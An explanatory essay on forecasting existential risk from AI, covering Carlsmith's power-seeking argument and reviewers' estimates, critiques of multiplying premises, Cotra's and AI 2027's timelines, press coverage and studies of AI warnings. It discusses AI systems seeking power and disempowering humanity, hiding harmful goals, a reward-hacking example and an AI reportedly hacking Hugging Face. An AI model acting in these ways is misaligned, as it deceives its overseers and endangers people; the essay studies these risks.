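Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities, and Carlsmith published those of the twelve who agreed. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, or about one in five million, to more than 77%. Seven were below Carlsmith's 5%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The table shows the superforecasters' final medians, from May 2023, alongside the estimates of five reviewers.

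| | APS possible | Incentives | Safe systems much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
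| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three of the steps, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems later, and thought that competition among many AI systems, along with good cybersecurity, would make misbehaviour fairly easy to correct. He also thought that systems that did take over might have values that were only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Each of these three views lowers the total by a factor of about two to two and a half, and together they account for the whole difference.

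Wallace and the software engineer reached the same overall probability for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, but thought that badly designed ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer was confident that the systems would come, but expected people to notice and correct smaller failures before a huge one happened. If a journalist had asked both for a p(doom), they would have seemed to agree. Yet a sudden jump in AI's abilities ought to alarm Wallace far more than the engineer, who would have more reason to worry after a serious accident that nobody learned from.

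Three of the twelve reviewers are hard to compare with the rest, because Thorstad's figures are extreme, Nate Soares merged several steps, and the second anonymous reviewer may have misread a question. The other nine broadly agreed about incentives (50–90%) and about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe (50–98%). They disagreed most about whether APS systems would be possible by 2070 (10–90%) and whether those systems would do a trillion dollars of damage (10–95%). So they disagreed partly about timing and partly about how well people would respond to early failures.

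The superforecasters' total alone is misleading. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's own account of the results, shows that they were more worried than he was about the first three steps. Multiplied together, their medians for those steps come to 42%, twice his 21%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would want these systems and would find safe ones hard to build. But they were less worried about what would follow, and put the chance of full disempowerment at 5%, compared with his 40%. Their 40% for the last step is harder to interpret, since whether the loss of human power would be a catastrophe is largely a moral question, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

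The exercise did little to narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and that he had lowered his estimate only somewhat, because he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was also unsure how much weight to give their estimates on questions so far in the future, where their record is less well established.

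### Does a long chain make the total too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, coined the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" for a flaw in such calculations. You can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and staying modestly uncertain about each one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, applied the charge to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that someone who says about 50% at every step gets about 1 in 2ⁿ after n steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspected that it came more from Carlsmith's method than from his evidence.

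Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give too low an answer if people don't update each one on the steps before it. Suppose that six steps all depend on how competently governments and companies respond to danger. There is a 50% chance that they respond badly, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. If they respond well, each has a 10% chance. A person who considers any single step alone would rightly say 50%, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Once the first step has happened, governments and companies are probably responding badly, so the chance of the second is 82%, and the later ones are higher still. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he did ask people to update, but Soares doubted that people raise their later figures enough.

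He also objected to splitting catastrophe, rather than survival, into premises. For humanity to survive until 2070, he suggested, we may need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles it competently. Somebody who cautiously gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%, and so doom at 77.5%. The same mild doubt about each premise makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version.

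Carlsmith had tried to guard against such effects in an appendix. A version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) also gives about 5%, but it is a poor test because he deliberately made the versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. Another version lists reasons why humanity will be fine and gives 95%. Soares pointed out that this is the same calculation for the opposite outcome, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the steps fails.

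In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims need many things to go a certain way. Multiplying the probabilities is right for a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. He thought an argument should have as many steps as its claim requires, and that three was about the minimum here, because AI has to arrive, the safety problem has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. He also denied that everything on Soares's list was strictly required, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. His own steps aren't all strictly required either, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of them failed. He thought such cases made up well under half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

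In the discussion of his earlier *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to divide a claim is also risky, because a single number can hide how many things have to happen. Another reader there, by contrast, thought 5% was far too low, since it meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

Several reviewers gave figures that help show how large the bias might be. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote that his six answers multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain might have lowered his answer even if the argument really has that many steps, and Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to that. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% and cited the fallacy as a reason. Soares got 77% from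 three steps and 69% from six. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly. One of them had answered 15% before the group discussion, although that person's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%.

All of these differences are in the direction Soares predicted. They don't prove that the product is wrong, because a direct guess can be too high for the reason Carlsmith gave, and a group's median overall answer needn't equal the product of its medians for each step. Even if the direct guesses are right, multiplying the steps lowered most of these totals by a factor of five or less, while the reviewers' estimates differed by a factor of several million. Kokotajlo and Thorstad's reasons for each step are therefore a likelier source of their disagreement than the multiplication.

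### The opposite complaint

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks some of the steps are far less plausible than Carlsmith does. His total is tiny mainly because he gave 0.1% to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to full disempowerment. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he sets out the six steps again without probabilities and argues that the support for two of them is too weak: that safe systems will be much harder to build, and that some unsafe ones will seek power over people.

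The usual support for both is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so many different agents will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that writers tend to conflate: power may help agents achieve most goals, agents may actually pursue power, and they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly shown the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

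Thorstad makes a similar point about misaligned AI. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, since its goals would differ from ours, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity. Researchers have found stranger errors in real systems, including one that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts such cases but notes that many involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand human instructions and morality much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

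That exchange is weak evidence of how the system would behave, because a system that meant harm would have every reason to give the same answer. Thorstad grants that such systems might hide their goals. The July hack of Hugging Face also suggests that an AI system can break rules it could presumably explain if asked, although hacking into a company's computers falls far short of taking power over humanity.

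The probabilities also change what Thorstad's objection can achieve. If Carlsmith had asserted that safe systems will be much harder to build, showing that nobody has established this would be enough to block his conclusion. But he gave it 40%, so he already thought it more likely to be false than true. Lowering that to 0.1% takes good reasons to believe it false, not just gaps in the case for it. The 2026 paper has some reasons of that kind, such as the moral understanding of language models, but they seem much too tentative for odds of a thousand to one. It also claims only that the leading arguments don't establish the step, which is less than the earlier review claimed. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how far Thorstad and Carlsmith still disagree.

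Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% did draw ridicule. One commenter on the reviews "guffawed" at it and advised calibration training, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with very low probabilities, but called some of the published numbers "pretty ridiculous". Neither discussed Thorstad's reasons in those comments.

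### What later writers kept

Later work has reused Carlsmith's premises more than the probabilities he attached to them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises with its own closely related claims and adds others, such as one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems. Five years after Carlsmith published the six premises, Thorstad still treated them as a leading version of the argument, but left out the percentages. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, borrowed only the definition of dangerous AI, and a commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* had to ask what its term "APS" stood for.

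People who quote a single step can garble it, as the newspapers garbled Hubinger's total. In a discussion among AI safety writers, one critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower claim, and the critic accepted the correction. The participant who made the correction agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy and put the step at 90–95%. A third thought even 90% was too low, since people are plainly trying to build such systems already, and offered to bet on it. Because the report stated the step separately, they needed only a few messages to settle what Carlsmith had claimed and could then argue about whether he was right.

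Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, built another chain from 11 claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". He holds that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one. In 2025 one of his debating opponents gave probabilities for nine of them. Simply multiplying the chances that each claim is false gives about a 3.7% chance that all nine are false. But one of the factors is a 20% chance that things go badly even after people have learned to keep superintelligent AI on their side, and the chain has already assumed that they haven't. Without that factor the product is about 18%. Long chains can therefore go wrong in a simpler way than Soares described, because some steps may not belong in the same chain.

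Economists tend to ask how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares futures in which advanced AI brings enormous wealth with others in which it takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later. It finds that a planner acting on behalf of everyone would spend heavily on safety even if the probability of catastrophe were low, and might sometimes prefer not to develop the technology at all. That preference can reverse if extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit, because a small chance of endless abundance then outweighs the chance of extinction. Even in that case, the planner would pay a good deal to lower the risk. For deciding whether to spend on safety, it matters less whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters are right about any particular step.

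The probabilities probably didn't win Carlsmith's argument many converts. Nobody measured what the reviewers believed before they read the report, and a majority of them ended up less worried than he was. The report also got a detailed hearing partly because his employer recruited the reviewers and paid Good Judgment. One reader was surprised at how few of the reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers. The reviewers' figures for each premise did show where well-informed people disagree, which a list of their overall estimates could not have shown.

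People who don't read the report see less of this. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a short summary that began as a student project, explains that Carlsmith multiplied several probabilities, then gives his 5% and his later figure of more than 10%. It describes the 5% as the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, but Carlsmith counted only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems. The news stories about Hubinger gave only a total, with no steps. So researchers seem to use the separate probabilities mainly to argue with one another, while most other people see only the final figure, often without the conditions that limit it.

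## What happens when the number is a date?

Carlsmith's 5% is hard to picture. Someone who hears that AGI may arrive around 2030 can compare the date with the end of a mortgage or a child's last year at school. People can also partly check a date when the year arrives, which they can't do with the probability of a one-off event. When a forecaster moves the date, journalists have a new story.

### From computation to a calendar

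In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. She modelled the narrower question of when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report became known as "biological anchors" because she estimated the computation needed by comparing it with natural processes. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Another is the computation involved in the evolution of human brains, about 10⁴¹ operations.

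Cotra gave each anchor a weight for how likely it was to be the right comparison. The weights added up to 90%, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight of the requirements that a developer could meet by then.

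As a simplified example, suppose you give 20% to a requirement that developers can meet by 2030, 40% to one they can meet by 2050, 30% to one they can meet by 2090, and 10% to a larger one. Your estimate is then 20% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 90% by 2090, with a median of 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Cotra's own results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

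In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked readers not to share her work "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only its key graphics. She also warned that the conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Alexander nevertheless expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding, since Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field. How much the forecast date actually affected funding is unclear.

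As with Carlsmith's premises, other people could change one of Cotra's assumptions and see how the estimate changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, recalled replacing the values he thought were wrong in her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at about 15%.

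Alexander looked back on the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, crediting Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive the AI boom but writing that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. His criticism is fair about the median but a little harsh on the forecast as a whole. Cotra had given a 10% chance by 2031, so the arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would be evidence against her forecast but wouldn't refute it.

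### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a detailed story of the following few years. In the story, AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and speed up AI research, which produces still better AI systems, a loop called an intelligence explosion. By December, AI is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing against China and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control.

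Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected all this in 2027. It was the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely year, and the median was later. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

| Arrival | Before 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 41% |

The most likely year is 2027, but this forecaster would bet five to one against it, and the cumulative probability reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. The median falls later than the mode like this whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as most AI timelines do.

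Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same day as the scenario, disclosed that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The authors kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031. The authors added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's foreword only in November 2025, more than seven months later.

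Lifland described a related problem with the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always chose the most likely outcome would leave it out. Yet over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A scenario that picks the most likely option at every step can therefore be less typical than one that includes a few surprises.

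The attention *AI 2027* received was at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. Lifland thought that Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, and that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Because *AI 2027* also had a plot, a skilled writer and a lead author who had left OpenAI, its success doesn't show how much the date contributed.

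### The model behind the story

The story came with forecasts to explain its dates. The timeline forecast relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If the horizon keeps doubling, you can estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take a programmer a month or a year.

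The estimated date depends on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. If the horizon is now one hour and AI needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, it has to double 11 times. At five months per doubling, that takes 55 months. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes only 34 months. The 21-month difference is about as long as the gap between the year in the title and the dates that many of its critics would have found less alarming. With the shrinking doubling time, the horizon also becomes infinite after 50 months.

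The sharpest criticism came from a writer who posts as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the forecast's equations and code. Its main objection was that this accelerating curve had too little justification in theory or in past data. Lifland had released a corrected version of the model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought it answered some of the objections, not most of them.

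Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. He accepted some of the technical points but rejected the argument that such forecasting has little value. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Publishing the calculation had let outsiders change the number, which rarely happens with a bare p(doom). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon would be long enough, and people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate.

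In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but disliked the word "bad" in its title. Readers of the critique, like readers of the AI 2027 scenario, could easily remember the title and little else.

### Later, then sooner

In January 2026, Lifland and his co-authors published a history of their median forecasts for AGI in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

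| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed by 11 years when they began AI 2027, which the title could hardly convey. Kokotajlo had earlier gone from about 2050 in early 2020 to a median of 2030 that November, although the later figure was for the point at which people could no longer avert disaster. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. These revisions, their largest, spanned decades but attracted hardly any notice. A later delay of about two and a half years made international news because Kokotajlo was by then publicly associated with 2027.

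*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. Progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, newer data raised the estimate to about 75%, which would move the jump up to roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Neither calculation allows for the slower growth in computing power and staff that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected, or for extra help from AI itself.

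The forecasts had already begun to shorten. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. New models had kept pace with the fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo had also made a judgement that the necessary horizon was one year rather than three, because a new Anthropic model impressed him. In August the forecasts shortened slightly again, and the authors felt more confident because they had added methods based on programmers' productivity and companies' revenue.

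The largest change came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from inside the company and estimated that its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would choose such a system with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland's previous median for its arrival was about 2030.

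The April post was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Updating in both directions is some evidence of good faith, because a campaigner who wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to announce a delay. It is weaker evidence of accuracy. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance, so he had been either unlucky or overconfident.

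### How the press reported the changes

*AI 2027* was in many newspapers again in January 2026, days after its authors published a new model with later dates. Several headlines were about the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was a reprinted Guardian story. *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, on the Croatian technology site Bug, said Kokotajlo had predicted humanity's destruction by 2027 and had now changed his mind. In the scenario, humanity is destroyed in 2030, and only in one ending. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

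Some articles also misreported the numbers. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose headline means that AI isn't developing fast enough and the end of the world must wait, gave the early 2030s as the earliest time at which AI could improve itself. The forecasters had given this about a 50% chance of happening sooner. Qubit and Bug also treated the lack of a new date for human extinction as a retreat. The new model covered only when AI would reach various abilities, so the missing date doesn't show whether the forecasters had changed their views on extinction.

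The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, traced much of the confusion to two mistakes. Several outlets had compared the old most likely year with a different kind of estimate, produced by running the model with the median value of every input. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs and labelled them as Lifland's. Many articles compared 2027 with the 2034 figure for superintelligence, which implies a delay of seven years. Kokotajlo's own median, which was for AGI rather than superintelligence, had moved later by about two and a half years.

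The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new modes prominently. Medians are also confusing to add and subtract. Lifland's median was 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AGI, so a reader would naturally infer a gap of three years. But his median for the gap was about 1.25 years, because medians of skewed forecasts don't simply add up.

Some journalists conveyed the uncertainty better. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of the Guardian's story, kept the explanation that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team expected later dates. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and his warning about uncertainty. Because so many of the articles drew on the Guardian's, counting them overstates how many journalists had looked at the forecast themselves.

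General news outlets seem to have paid less attention to the shorter forecasts. The April post was about software engineers' jobs, which made it harder to write about than a delay to a predicted catastrophe, and by November editors had plenty of other alarming AI news. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), or "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", gave METR's range of uncertainty and stressed that the 80% was a guess. But its one-line summary reported that the forecast had moved forward by five months, which was the lead over the scenario's schedule. The forecasts had moved by a year or more.

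### What the revisions cost

In November 2025 Kokotajlo admitted that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and people who had never believed the scenario used this against it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, had called it a work of fiction when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled, and that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's own claim was less definite. His median was 2030, and in the 2026 interview Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027.

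The damage may have extended to the wider argument. Twyman writes in a personal newsletter, *Daily AI Report from D.C*, that commentators thought AI was in a slump early in 2026, partly because of the later *AI 2027* dates, until new programming tools changed their minds. The newsletter is weak evidence, but it fits Marcus's claim that a good deal of national policy had rested on the earlier dates.

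Others, such as Mowshowitz, kept listening. In November 2026 he summarised the new forecast at length and thought it moved in the right direction, though he wrote that people should have made many of these changes months earlier. His and Marcus's reactions don't show how readers in general respond. Controlled experiments on how people judge a forecaster whose prediction was wrong are better evidence.

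Checking the dates has not settled the dispute. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. There, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly since June than *AI 2027* implied. Naam thought the gap was widening during the same months in which METR found Anthropic's progress accelerating. But METR studied a different company and based its estimate on test scores, mostly from tasks with clear goals, and real work is messier. Readers could conclude that the scenario is ahead of schedule if they trust the tests, or badly behind if they trust OpenAI's data.

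### One year or many?

Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* had made many people focus on the timeline more than he and his co-authors had expected. Some fixed on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median estimate. He still thought that many people had moved in the right direction, toward the view that AGI could come soon. He was disappointed by how few people built on the work. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but received none as exciting as they had hoped. But he thought that people who entered AI safety because of the scenario now had a clearer picture of the danger.

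Politicians' remarks suggest they took different things from the scenario. When Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025, he was talking about an AI arms race between the United States and China, which is part of the plot and doesn't depend on the year. Krishnan's reported anger makes sense only if he understood 2027 as a promise.

The authors sometimes do this too. The full title of their November post includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although the post gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, worried that people were starting to treat full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He advised making plans that would work whether or not it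 came in 2027, and describing such plans means naming more than one year. By then, the AI Futures Project had published its next scenario, titled *AI 2040*.

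## Do people take a risk more seriously when it comes with a number?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave randomly chosen people the same AI warning with and without its number, so it is hard to tell how much the date in *AI 2027* contributed to its success. Researchers have compared different AI warnings, and they have compared numbers with words on other subjects, such as climate change, military operations and sport. Any answer has to combine the two kinds of study, which takes some guesswork.

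### Which warnings change people's minds about AI

AI Impacts came closest to testing this, in four rough polls of about 570 Americans described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. People first gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave their probability again. Most of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

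In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%. The music argument was third from last at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So ratings of how compelling a warning is seem to be a poor guide to whether people believe it.

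The argument from expert opinion did worst. According to a comment under the post, respondents were told that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. But the respondents' median estimate was 11%, so at least half of them already put the risk at about twice the experts' figure or more. The 5% may have reassured them, or their answers may have drifted towards the last number they saw. They may also have distrusted experts. AI Impacts didn't test a version without the 5%, so we can't separate these explanations.

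Counterarguments affected people's estimates more than the arguments did. In its first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. News stories about AI risk often quote a sceptic, so their readers are probably in much the same position as the people in the first poll.

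The arguments were also short. One reader of the list wrote that they were worried about AI but that none of the ten arguments explained why very well. Longer arguments may change people's views more. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the median estimate among the 89 people surveyed rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

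Climate campaigners have tested appeals to expert opinion much more thoroughly, usually by telling people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. These messages substantially correct people's beliefs about what scientists think, but they change people's own beliefs only slightly and their support for public action hardly at all. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 people, tested whether the message works partly by changing how credible climate scientists seem.

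AI campaigners can't easily copy the climate message, because the two figures mean different things. The 97% is the share of experts who accept a claim, so it makes the claim sound almost certain, whereas the AI researchers' 5% is the probability of the event itself and makes it sound improbable. A closer equivalent would be something like "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance", which puts a large number before the small one. Harris and Raskin used that form in their talk, which may be part of why their version spread.

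Hardly any of these experiments measured whether people would pass a message on. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* comes nearest, with two preregistered experiments that measured people's willingness to raise awareness. Messages about scientific agreement increased that willingness only indirectly, by convincing people that scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope. The experiments were about the good that AI can do, and hope may not work the same way for a message about extinction. They also measured stated willingness, and people often don't do what they say they are willing to do.

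### Headlines, experts and focus groups

The largest experiments on AI warnings used headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. They measured belief, mainly by asking how capable AI was of causing various outcomes.

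People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the effect was 0.28 points in one study and 0.25 in another, or 6–7% of the range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent sign that talk of extinction made people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which critics of such talk had feared. People rated the present harms as more likely than a catastrophe, whatever they had read.

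Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, asking how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated. Each then read one of four texts, assigned at random, and answered again. Three of the texts were warnings, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Field found no significant change in the answers.

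That result is weaker than it sounds, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing only the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a full point on the five-point scale for Field's statement about catastrophic risks. A typical warning moves people by much less. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes a test more sensitive, but a small effect could still have gone unnoticed.

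Participants rated an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most favourably, but their written comments are more relevant to this question. Among the criticisms that Field published, one respondent mocked forecasting AI from so many orders of magnitude of improvement in so many years, and another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. Both were probably writing about the excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues from such trends. These two readers found the case less believable because of its numbers. But they were experts who could see how such figures might be wrong, and a general reader might not react this way.

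Other tests have measured what people say would make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

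Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, that people misjudge exponential growth, and that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They concede that no experiment has confirmed these mechanisms for AI. If they are right, adding a percentage would not help much, because a 10% chance of an abstract event is still abstract. But asking people to choose between messages shows only which is stronger, so even the weakest of the 18 might do some good. Wording can also matter a lot. One message about an AI therapist, told as a brief story, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

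Messages about extinction can also get attention without persuading anyone to act. *Paper Summary*, which summarizes research by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, covers ten surveys, each of 50 people who had read or watched an item about AI risk. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% became more aware of the danger. With samples of 50, each percentage could easily be off by 12 or 13 points, but there is still a real gap between the most and least effective items. A commenter warned that the website used to recruit participants attracts unusually liberal and educated people.

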